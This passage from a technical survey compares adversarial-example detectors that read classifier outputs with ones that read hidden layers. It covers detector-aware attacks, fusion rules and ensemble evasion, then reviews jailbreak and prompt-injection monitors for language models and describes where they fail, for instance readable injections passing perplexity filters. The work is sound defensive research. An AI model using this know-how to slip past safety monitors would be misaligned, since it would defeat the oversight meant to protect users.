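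The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system, which either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x.

The new classifier never rejects an image. It first runs the system on the image x̂ and uses the system's label if there is one. If the system rejects x̂, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and uses that image's label.

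To see why this works, suppose that an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂.

- If the system accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
- If the system rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it.
- Whatever image the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x. By the triangle inequality it is within ε of x, so the label that the system gives it is correct.

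The new classifier is therefore right in every case. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, although this detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

The theorem gives a quick way to check published claims. The share of images on which a system is robust is at least 100% minus the sum of its false positive rate, the share of attacks it misses and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% for L2 changes of up to 4, which implied a classifier at least 56% accurate against changes of up to 2, while the best known classifier was 10% accurate.

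Twelve of the fourteen detectors that Tramèr checked implied a classifier better than any known at the time. These are the figures for some of the detectors described earlier:

| Detector | Data | Limit ε for detection | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Noise test on logits | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
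| Kernel density with dropout | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| LID | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |

Most of these detectors had been tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Their published detection rates may be accurate for those attacks, but the table makes it implausible that the rates would hold against every attack within the limit. The noise test shows that a claim can also fail when it looks modest enough to be true, since the attack that matched clean logits reduced its detection rate to zero.

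Robust detection could still be possible despite the theorem. The classifier it constructs has to solve a hard optimisation problem and would be far too slow to use, so a fast robust detector could in principle exist even if no fast classifier were equally robust. Tramèr doubts that this gap offers much hope, because nobody knows how to build more robust classifiers even when they are allowed to be slow. The obstacle appears to be a shortage of training data rather than computing time, yet the construction would turn a robust detector into such a classifier with no more data than the defender has already used.

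Detection also keeps an advantage over robust classification, because it covers changes twice as large. Results with mathematical guarantees closely match this factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector was robust on 37% of images to changes of up to 8/255, and the best certified classifier was robust on 39% to changes of up to 4/255. The proof requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch of limited size onto the image.

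### Training on detector-aware attacks

The most direct defense against attackers who know the detector is to train it on the attacks they would use. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, did this for separate detector networks that take the image itself as input. With an L∞ limit of 16/255, their detectors had AUROCs of 1.00 on ordinary PGD examples. On detector-aware attacks from Bryniarski and colleagues, the average AUROC was about 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and close to zero for a house-number dataset and a subset of ImageNet. After training on such attacks, the averages rose to between 0.98 and 0.99.

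These results are probably too good. One of the CIFAR-10 detectors let almost no attacks through at a 5% false positive rate, and its classifier was right on 94% of clean images. By Tramèr's calculation, the system would be robust on about 89% of images at 16/255, which implies that a classifier could be 89% accurate under attack at 8/255. Pintor and colleagues measured 64% at that limit for a leading adversarially trained classifier. Lapid and colleagues also found that attacks generally succeeded less often as the limit on the change grew. A larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does, so the best attack cannot get worse, and the search must have missed adversarial examples at the larger limits.

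*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) reports more modest and more believable results. The verifier, a second network that checks the classifier's answer, is trained on hard examples perturbed within an L∞ limit of 8/255. Each example is meant to make the classifier predict a chosen wrong class, lower the verifier's probability for the right class, and produce hidden activations typical of the wrong class. The verifier learns to give these examples their original labels and to keep agreeing with the classifier on clean images.

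Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared the verifier with two output-based scores and two hidden-layer detectors, and attacked each through its own score. One of the hidden-layer detectors was a version of Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between activations. The other was a logistic regression trained on activations. The table shows how many successful adversarial examples got past each detector, averaged over three training runs, with thresholds set for about 5% false positives:

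| Detector | Reads | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Outputs | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | Outputs | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance | Hidden layers | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Activation classifier | Hidden layers | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Verifier | Outputs of a second network | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, L2 attack | Outputs of a second network | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

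Informed attackers got past every detector in the first four rows almost every time, so those rows give no reason to prefer either kind. The verifier did much better but still missed more than half of the L∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, its results imply that the system was robust on about 30% of images at 8/255. That is well below the level that would be surprising given Tramèr's theorem, so it is easier to believe than the 89% above.

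Two other L∞ attacks that the verifier had not trained on got past it about as often (57.5% and 57.1% on CIFAR-10). This is weak evidence that the verifier generalizes to new attacks, because both also used gradients to target it, and one ended with PGD. The L2 attack differed more from the training attacks and nearly always succeeded on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Some of that difference may come from how much each attack could change the image. The L2 attack had a limit of 3.0, while on 32 × 32 images an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74. This could also explain why the result was reversed on STL-10. Its photographs measure 96 × 96 pixels, so if the networks took them at full size, the L∞ limit would allow an L2 change of up to 5.2, and the L2 attack would have had the smaller limit. A test with matched limits would show whether the verifier is weak against L2 attacks specifically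 or against larger changes of any kind.

In ablations, Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed one part of the method at a time. Without training on detector-aware attacks, the verifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01 and 99.8% of attacks got past it, so a second network does not provide protection by itself. None of the four detectors it was compared with had this training, so the table mostly shows the benefit of the training and is weak evidence on whether a detector should use outputs or hidden layers.

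Guidance from the hidden layers made detection slightly worse. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far stopped requiring the training examples to imitate the wrong class's activations, the verifier's AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.81 to 0.86 on SVHN. The share of CIFAR-10 attacks that evaded it fell from 57% to 51%. The guidance improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images, but users see the classifier's answers, not the verifier's, so this matters mainly if it reduces false alarms.

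The experiment leaves open whether hidden layers help against informed attackers, because it used the activations only to shape the training examples, with a small weight in the loss, and not to compute the score. A fairer test would give a hidden-layer detector the same detector-aware training as the verifier and attack both in the same way. The GraphRectify experiments are weak evidence that such a detector could do far better than the two in the table. Detectors trained from scratch on hidden activations had an average AUROC of 0.84 against detector-aware attacks in those experiments, though the attacks and networks were different.

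## Combining output and hidden-layer signals

A defender who runs the classifier can compute both an output score and a hidden-layer score for every input. The case for using both has four premises: the hidden layers hold information that the outputs lack, the two kinds of detector miss different attacks, a combined detector can therefore catch more attacks without raising more false alarms, and an attacker who knows the system has more conditions to meet. How well these premises hold depends partly on the fusion rule, which turns the scores into one decision.

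### Fusion rules

The simplest rule rejects an input if either detector flags it. Suppose two detectors each flag 5% of clean inputs, and their errors are independent. Both accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of clean inputs, so the pair's false positive rate is 9.75%. To bring this back to 5%, the defender has to adjust the thresholds so that each detector flags only about 2.5% of clean inputs. If the errors are not independent, the pair's false positive rate can be anywhere from 5%, when both detectors flag the same clean inputs, to 10%, when they never flag the same one.

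A detector with a tighter threshold also catches fewer attacks. Suppose a detector catches 85% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate and 75% at 2.5%. Adding a second detector then helps only if it catches more than 40% of the attacks that the first one misses at the tighter threshold.

Fisher's method, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, adds up the evidence instead. It starts by converting each score into a p-value, the share of clean inputs that look at least as suspicious. If 60 of 1,000 clean images score as high as the new input or higher, its p-value is 0.06. This puts scores with different units on the same scale. For k independent p-values, the statistic

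X = −2 Σᵢ ln pᵢ

follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom on clean inputs. With two p-values whose product is q, the combined p-value works out as q(1 − ln q). For p-values of 0.08 and 0.06, q is 0.0048 and the combined p-value is 0.0048 × 6.34, or about 0.03. Neither score is suspicious enough on its own at a 5% threshold, but together they are.

Fisher's method can also dilute a clear warning. The harmonic mean of the p-values, another way to combine them, gives more weight to the smallest one:

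| P-values | Either fires, 2.5% each | Fisher's method | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 and 0.06 | Accept | 0.030 | 0.069 |
| 0.02 and 0.90 | Reject | 0.090 | 0.039 |

At a 5% threshold, Fisher's method rejects only the input in the top row, and the other two rules reject only the input in the bottom row. Fisher's method therefore suits attacks that affect both scores moderately. If output-based and hidden-layer detectors do miss different attacks, many attacks will affect one score strongly and the other not at all, which favours the either-fires rule.

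The formula also assumes that the scores are independent. If two scores always gave the same p-value, a nominal 5% threshold would flag every input with p-values below 0.093, so the real false positive rate would be 9.3%. A defender can correct this by using the combined scores of clean images to set the threshold.

Logistic regression learns how much each score should count. For scores s₁ and s₂, it estimates the probability of an attack as

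P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)))

The defender has to fit the weights w to examples of attacks. Each weight has a single sign, so the regression can fail on scores that some attacks raise and others lower, such as confidence and dropout uncertainty. Suppose the fitted weights are 2 for uncertainty and 1 for distance from the training data, with both scores measured in standard deviations from the clean average. A confident attack with an uncertainty of −1.5 and a distance of 2.5 gets a total of −0.5, which makes it less suspicious than an average clean image.

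A one-class model avoids this by learning which combinations of scores are normal, using only clean inputs. Suppose confidence and closeness to the training images have a correlation of 0.9 on clean inputs, and an attacked image is 1.5 standard deviations above average in confidence and 1.5 below average in closeness. Neither value is unusual on its own, but the squared Mahalanobis distance of the pair from the clean average is 45, whereas 95% of clean images would be below 6 if the scores were Gaussian. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average on both scores has a squared distance of only 2.4. The model can therefore detect a confident prediction for an image with few close neighbours, which is what strong PGD attacks tend to produce.

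To save time, the defender can run a fast check before a slow one. Suppose checking confidence takes almost no time and a hidden-layer check takes 20 milliseconds. If the system immediately accepts the most confident 90% of inputs, the average time falls to 2 milliseconds. But PGD examples usually have very high confidence, so the system would accept them without running the check that could detect them. Using the fast check only to reject inputs avoids this problem but saves very little time, because nearly all traffic is clean and still needs the slow check.

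### Systems that use both

Feinman and colleagues combined dropout disagreement and kernel density in one detector, which did better than either score alone. They showed the separate results only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state. On SVHN, the combined AUROC was 0.82 for BIM examples that stopped at the decision boundary and 0.999 for those that continued past it.

Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, gave the raw values to a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat surface that best separates two groups of points. For CIFAR-10, its input was the 2,048 activations of the last hidden layer and the ten softmax probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest. Sorting discards which class each probability belongs to and keeps only how the probability is spread. They wanted to catch every input that the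 classifier gets wrong, whether or not an attacker caused the mistake. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10, with a separate SVM trained for each row:

| Input | Maximum softmax probability | SVM on activations and softmax |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.830 | 0.980 |
| CW L2 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| CW L∞ | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| PGD | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.930 | 0.939 |

The 0.999 for confidence on PGD was probably calculated by treating high confidence as suspicious, since PGD examples had nearly 100% confidence on average. Gorbett and Blanchard also trained one SVM on all the kinds of error together. Its overall AUROC was 0.969, against 0.925 for confidence, but it failed on PGD because the other errors tended to have lower confidence. A linear SVM, like logistic regression, can treat either high or low confidence as suspicious, but not both. They recommend a separate model for PGD.

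They did not test an SVM without the ten softmax probabilities, so it is unclear whether these add anything to the 2,048 hidden-layer activations. The combination beats confidence alone, but the hidden layer could account for all of the improvement.

SFAD, the detector in *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021), trains extra classifiers on the network's features. It rejects an input if these classifiers abstain, if their confidence is low, or if their prediction differs from the original network's. In the benchmark by Aldahdooh and colleagues, SFAD was generally the best detector on MNIST, outperformed most others on transferred attacks, and caught all the attacks that used only the model's answers.

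The SFAD paper also tested the checks separately at a 10% false positive rate. The abstention and confidence checks were both effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but less so when larger changes to an image made its features resemble those of training images, as happened with some PGD examples. SFAD's confidence scores come from the same features as its other checks, so an attack that makes those features look normal can weaken several checks at once.

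### Information the outputs lose

The logits z are a function of the last hidden layer h, so h contains at least as much information about whether an input is adversarial. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, I(A; z) ≤ I(A; h), where A indicates whether the input is adversarial. The original pixels contain at least as much information as h for the same reason, but that doesn't mean detectors should read only pixels. A detector's performance also depends on how much of the information it can extract in practice.

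For the same reason, an output score can help even when it is redundant in principle. In the earlier example with two hidden units, Mahalanobis distance accepted an unclear image of a dog to which the classifier gave a probability of only 0.77. A confidence threshold could have rejected it, although both scores came from the same two activations.

The inequality also applies only to a single run of the network. The prediction on a blurred copy is not determined by the original image's last hidden layer, so feature squeezing and dropout can supply information that a detector that reads that layer once does not have.

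An experiment on very confident mistakes gives the clearest evidence that the hidden layer holds usable information. Gorbett and Blanchard selected CIFAR-10 errors to which the network gave a confidence above 0.99999, excluding PGD. Confidence separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.513, close to guessing, while the SVM reached 0.922. The other softmax probabilities can hardly explain the difference, because they add up to less than 0.00001.

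Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, provide a more direct comparison. Their detector, JTLA, finds an input's k nearest clean images at each layer and counts how many belong to each class. It then measures how far these counts are from what is normal for the predicted class:

T = Σᵢ kᵢ log(kᵢ / (kπᵢ))

Here kᵢ is the number of neighbours from class i, and πᵢ is the usual share of neighbours from that class. Suppose that the neighbours of clean dog images are usually 90% dogs and 10% cats. An image with nine dog neighbours and one cat neighbour has T = 0, while one with three dogs and seven cats has T = 10.3. JTLA converts each layer's T into a p-value and combines these using Fisher's method. It also repeats the calculation for every other class, because an adversarial cat image classified as a dog should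 look abnormal for a dog and fairly normal for a cat.

JTLA is mainly a test of fusion across layers, and Raghuram and colleagues did not design it to join an output-based detector to a hidden-layer one. But it also reads the pixels and the logits, so they could compare the logits alone with all the layers. The table uses a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates below 20%:

| Data and attack | Logits only | Last three layers | All layers |
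|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.803 |
| SVHN, CW | 0.854 | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.764 | 0.766 | 0.779 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.938 |

The extra layers clearly helped on SVHN, helped slightly against PGD on CIFAR-10, and did not help against CW on CIFAR-10. Raghuram and colleagues point out that CW works directly on the logits, so its traces should be strongest in the logits. Both attacks were mild, since PGD could change each pixel value by only 1/255 and CW used its low-confidence setting, κ = 0. The hidden layers might help more against attacks that make the classifier very confident.

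### Attacks that one kind misses

Feinman and colleagues added a dropout score to catch adversarial images that the density score misses because they lie close to the training images of the wrong class. The dropout score should work near the decision boundary, where predictions made with different units dropped disagree. But they also describe images that lie close to the wrong class and far from the boundary. Neither score is well suited to detecting these, so a strong attacker would aim to produce them.

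The benchmark results described earlier show how much a combined detector could gain from such differences. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught 8% of L∞ PGD examples and 74% of L2 ones, while LID caught 94% and 31%. A system that rejected an image when either detector flagged it would have caught at least 94% of the L∞ examples and 74% of the L2 ones. Its false positive rate would have been between 10% and 15%, depending on how often the two detectors flagged the same clean images.

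Some of that gain would come from the extra false positives, but probably not much. If a defender raised each detector's false positive rate to 15% by flagging more inputs at random, LID's detection rate on the L2 attack would rise from 31% to only 35%, and squeezing's detection rate on the L∞ attack would rise from 8% to 18%. The combination would therefore still have a much better worst case. However, Aldahdooh and colleagues trained LID separately for each attack, and a defender would not know in deployment which version to use.

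Detectors can also complement each other when none of them uses the outputs. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, tested a Mahalanobis detector, an LID detector and a one-class SVM, all of which read the hidden layers. When they compared the detectors in pairs, both detectors caught most of the adversarial examples, but a substantial number were caught by only one of the two. To show that an output score adds something special, an experiment would therefore have to compare it with a second hidden-layer score.

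### Gains at the same false positive rate

Craighero and colleagues combined their three detectors in a system called ENAD. Each detector scores four layers, and a logistic regression combines the twelve scores. ENAD doesn't use the classifier's outputs, though the researchers propose adding detectors that do in later work. It is still a useful test of fusion, because they ran every detector both alone and in combination.

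When they trained the detectors on the same attack they tested, ENAD had the best AUROC in 22 of 24 settings. The gains were largest on the harder attacks, DeepFool and CW. They then trained everything on FGSM and tested it on the other three attacks. The table compares ENAD with the best of its three members in each setting:

| Data, network and attack | Best member, same attack | ENAD, same attack | Best member, FGSM only | ENAD, FGSM only |
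|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet, CW | 0.902 | 0.915 | 0.880 | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet, DeepFool | 0.793 | 0.831 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet, BIM | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.603 |
| SVHN, ResNet, CW | 0.933 | 0.946 | 0.897 | 0.817 |

After training on FGSM alone, ENAD had the best AUROC in only 7 of 18 settings. Its drop to 0.603 on BIM shows how a trained fusion rule can fail. LID had separated FGSM examples from clean images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, so the regression could be expected to give it a large weight. But LID's AUROC on BIM was 0.31, which means it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. This lowered the combined score's AUROC even though Mahalanobis distance still detected BIM very well.

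The comparison is a little unfair to ENAD because a defender would not know in advance which member would do best. The one-class SVM alone would still have been a safer choice in this test, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.996 across the 18 settings.

Gorbett and Blanchard found a similar problem when they left one kind of error out of the SVM's training data and then tested the SVM on it. It did slightly worse than confidence alone on FGSM examples (AUROC 0.822 against 0.830) and much worse on ordinary mistakes (0.863 against 0.930). It did better on photographs of house numbers (0.987 against 0.954) and slightly better on corrupted images. A combined detector can therefore do worse than one of its inputs on a kind of error left out of its training data, even when that input needs no training.

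A detector with a better AUROC can also raise more false alarms at the detection rate a defender wants. With thresholds set to catch 95% of L∞ CW examples on ImageNet, the SVM had a false positive rate of 44%, compared with 32% for confidence. For L2 CW examples, the rates were 24% and 22%. For FGSM examples, the SVM had no false positives, while confidence had a rate of 22%. Each SVM was trained on the same attack it was tested on, so the poor results on CW can't be explained by the attack being unfamiliar.

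Fusion rules fitted only to clean images avoid learning the wrong weights. Raghuram and colleagues compared three such rules: Fisher's method, the harmonic mean, and a one-class rule that uses the distance from an input's vector of layer scores to those of clean images. Fisher's method did best or tied for best in nearly every test, although it assumes that the scores are independent, which is unlikely for neighbouring layers. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the one-class rule did worse because it needs many clean examples of each class. Adding p-values for every pair of layers made almost no difference.

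The combination rules performed similarly, with Fisher's method ahead of the harmonic mean by less than 0.01 on the measure in the JTLA table. The choice of rule might matter more when combining a confidence score with a hidden-layer score than when combining scores from neighbouring layers of one network. When PGD makes confidence look better than normal, the confidence score's p-value is near 1, and Fisher's method lets it partly offset a low p-value from the hidden layer. A defender expecting such attacks would probably do better with the either-fires rule or a one-class model.

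### More conditions for the attacker

An attacker who knows about a combined detector has to find an image that fools the classifier and keeps every detection score below its threshold. Adding a detector can remove such images but not add any, so the attack cannot get easier in principle, though it may not get much harder either.

Warren He and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three detectors that different teams had designed independently: Gong and colleagues' separate network, which takes the pixels as input; Metzen and colleagues' network, which is attached to a middle layer; and kernel density in the last hidden layer. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it. To attack the system, the researchers put the detectors' scores on a common scale and treated the highest, D = maxⱼ Dⱼ, as the score of a single detector. They could then merge this detector with the classifier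 using Carlini and Wagner's method, and attack the result directly.

The attack's average L2 change was 0.18, up from 0.11 for the undefended network, a reported increase of 60%. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.18 is less than 1/255 per value, so nobody would notice it.

They suspected that examples built to evade one detector also evade the others, and measured how often this happened:

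| Built to evade | Evades separate network | Evades middle-layer network | Evades kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Middle-layer network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The table only partly supports their explanation. Kernel density added very little, since more than 90% of the examples that evaded either of the other detectors also evaded it. But each of the two trained networks caught about half of the examples built to evade the other, and about 80% of those built to evade kernel density. The ensemble would therefore give real protection against an attacker who knew about only one detector, but an attacker who targets all three together does not need examples built against one detector to transfer to the others.

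The strongest reply is that none of the three detectors uses the outputs, so this experiment did not test an output score combined with a hidden-layer score. He et al. used only the density half of Feinman et al.'s detector. They left out dropout disagreement, which had forced Carlini and Wagner to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10. A combination that included it might have been much harder to evade.

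The attack also had to change the input more to evade the ensemble than to evade a single detector. In Carlini and Wagner's earlier work, evading the middle-layer network alone raised the average change by about a third, though on a different network. Extra conditions can therefore make evasion somewhat harder. But the common L∞ limit of 8/255 allows almost ten times the L2 change that the attack on the ensemble needed, so the effect would have to be far larger to stop an attacker within that limit.

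Whether an output score adds a real condition depends on how the detector obtains it. Suppose the attacker makes the last hidden layer of an adversarial image nearly match that of a clean dog. Since z = Wh + b, the logits can differ by at most

‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖h′ − h‖

where ‖W‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. If the activations match exactly, the logits, confidence, margin and energy do too. A confidence threshold then adds nothing to a detector that already demands normal activations in that layer. Most hidden-layer scores are looser than this and accept many activation patterns, some of which give low confidence, so the threshold can still exclude some images. It mainly excludes those near the decision boundary, and an attacker can usually move away from the boundary cheaply.

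When an output score comes from several runs, the attacker must also make the outputs look normal after the defender blurs the input or removes random units. Matching the activations of the original image does not ensure this. Squeezing, noise and dropout are therefore more promising to combine with a hidden-layer detector than a confidence threshold is, even though informed attackers have defeated each of them separately.

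Requiring an attack to satisfy many output conditions may make it only modestly harder. He et al. attacked a system of 21 classifiers for handwritten digits, one covering all ten digits and the others each trained on a subset of them. The system treats an input as suspicious when the classifiers disagree. The attack added up the losses of all the classifiers that could output the target class, and it succeeded every time in finding images on which they all agreed. The average L2 change was 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier.

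A combined detector can perform much better against an attack on one of its scores than against an attack on the whole system. Raghuram and colleagues built an attack that changes which clean images are nearest to the input in the hidden layers, and aimed it at the version of JTLA that uses Fisher's method. On MNIST, that version got much worse as the changes to the image grew, while the one-class rule, using scores from the same layers, did better than all the other detectors. On SVHN, the noise test on logits ranked these adversarial examples better than JTLA did. Both results fit the idea that other scores can still detect an attack aimed at one score. But the attacker knew only part of the detector and did not try to evade the noise test, so neither result shows that these scores would still work against an attack on the whole system.

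Craighero and colleagues expect ENAD's members to be hard to fool all at once because they are varied, but they did not test this and call for future work to do so. Tramèr's theorem is a reason for caution because it applies to combined detectors as well as single ones. Training on detector-aware attacks may also matter more than the number of signals, since the verifier in *Learning to Verify* did far better with such training than without it.

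### Cost, delay and calibration

Adding a confidence score to a hidden-layer detector takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier already computes its logits. Feature squeezing needs an extra run of the classifier for every squeezer, and Feinman and colleagues' dropout score needs 50 runs. These runs also produce hidden activations, so a defender can compare both outputs and hidden layers across runs, as Jonas and Evans did with squeezed copies of the input.

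Output-based detectors are therefore not always the cheap part of a combined system. Raghuram and colleagues measured how many minutes several detectors took for each of the five rounds of their tests:

| Detector | Reads | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTLA with Fisher's method | All layers | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden layers | 15.1 | 4.2 |
| LID | All layers | 49.7 | 100.8 |
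| Noise test | Logits | 142.9 | 33.6 |

The noise test was the slowest on CIFAR-10 because it runs the network on many noisy copies of each input, which takes longer on a larger network. The times depend on the software and include some tuning, so they are only a rough guide to the delay a user would notice. JTLA was faster partly because it first reduces each layer to fewer dimensions and searches for approximate neighbours. ENAD's computing time is roughly the sum of the times of the detectors it combines, and the one-class SVM takes up most of it.

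A defender also has to calibrate a combined detector, and the probability from a logistic regression can be misleading. ENAD labels an input adversarial if this probability is above 0.5, but its regression is trained on equal numbers of clean, noisy and adversarial images, so a third of its examples are attacks. If only 1 in 1,000 inputs is adversarial in practice, an input given a probability of 99% has about a 17% chance of being adversarial, even if the regression was perfectly calibrated on its training data. The probabilities may still rank inputs well, but the defender should set the threshold using clean traffic.

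The either-fires rule needs more clean data than a single detector, because each threshold has to be stricter. With 1,000 clean images, a 2.5% threshold depends on the 25 most suspicious ones, and the real false positive rate could by chance be as high as 3.5%. If this happened to two independent detectors, their combined rate would be 6.9% instead of the intended 5%. A change in the traffic, such as a new camera that adds noise, could also raise both rates at once. The defender could catch such increases by checking the combined rate on recent clean inputs, and then reset the thresholds.

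## The same choice in language models

A company that runs a chatbot can also monitor either its model's outputs or its hidden layers, but the attacks are different. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to write something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Unlike an adversarial image, which has to stay within ε of an original photograph, a jailbreak has no original to stay close to and can be any length. Whether the resulting text is harmful depends on a policy.

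Many harmful requests also involve no trick, and many harmless ones look like attacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that prompts for cyberattacks closely resemble common and valuable requests for help with defence. Monitors for language models are therefore mostly built to detect harm rather than tampering. Tramèr's theorem doesn't directly apply to language models, because it assumes a fixed distance around each input within which the right answer stays the same.

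A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes hidden activations, then a logit and a probability for every possible next token. A score computed from those probabilities is output-based in the same sense as a confidence threshold. A separate classifier that reads the prompt or the reply has its own weights and does not use the probabilities the guarded model assigned to the text, so it is closer to Gong and colleagues' separate network, which took the pixels as input.

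### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. For a prompt of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

If a language model gives every token in its input a probability of 1/20, the input's perplexity is 20. An image classifier has no such score because it gives probabilities only for the possible labels, not for its input.

Some automated attacks append a suffix that looks like gibberish. The search that generates the suffix picks tokens for their effect on the model rather than their meaning, so each one is improbable given the tokens before it. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tests a filter that rejects prompts above a perplexity threshold, and a windowed version that checks stretches of the prompt separately. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has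 a perplexity of 5,000. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of about 60, which could easily pass, but a window covering only the suffix has a perplexity of 5,000.

A fluent prompt has low perplexity whatever it asks for. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test of a perplexity filter on hostile instructions hidden in emails that the model retrieves. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. The filter may need almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway.

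Attackers can also aim for low perplexity. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, attacks that did so almost always got past the plain filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one. Most image detectors did worse against informed attackers. However, the filters were tested on attacks available in 2023, and they can also reject harmless prompts.

### Altered copies of a prompt

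Gibberish suffixes are improbable, and small changes can also stop them working. *SmoothLLM* (2023) reports that randomly inserting 10% more characters into a suffix, or overwriting a continuous block of 10% of it, cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. The paper's defence makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and aggregates the outputs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this defence as a wrapper for any language model.

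SmoothLLM is the closest counterpart to feature squeezing, since both rely on an attack being more fragile than the content it hides in. If the defender alters five copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the replies, a jailbreak that works on each copy with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others, succeeds about 6% of the time. But a fluent jailbreak that survives the changes with a probability of 0.9 succeeds about 99% of the time, so voting makes it slightly more reliable. The defender also has to generate a reply for each copy instead of just one.

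*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) finds that changing characters in a prompt gives only moderate protection against attacks that reword the prompt, and lowers performance too much on ordinary prompts. It proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning instead.

*Gradient Cuff* (2024) uses a refusal loss, which is 1 minus the probability that the model refuses a prompt. The defender estimates this probability from several sampled replies. If the model refuses seven times out of ten, the loss is 0.3 and the detector rejects the prompt at once. If it refuses twice, the loss is 0.8, and the detector then estimates how steeply the loss changes when the numbers that represent the prompt shift slightly. A steep slope is suspicious because it suggests that whether the model answers depends on the exact wording. This resembles Roth and colleagues'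 noise test on images.

Gradient Cuff beat earlier defences against six attacks, but the tests used two models of about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by now. Like SmoothLLM, it also depends on the model having been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the model doesn't treat any version of a request as harmful, neither method has much to detect.

### Classifiers that read the text

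Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses separate classifiers that don't depend on the guarded model's judgement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that checks the prompt and another that checks the reply as the model generates it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples produced from a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permitted content.

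In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that the original system refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased compute by 23%. It could also miss harmful replies that look harmless without the prompt. They replaced the system's two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that judges the reply together with the prompt. Paid testers then found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. But the exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run.

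The guarded model can also classify its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking for a safety assessment. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations flagged by a stronger classifier, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed. The method adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens. A 1% false positive rate would be high for blocking replies, but the assessment comes after the reply and includes a priority score for human review.

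### Linear probes on activations

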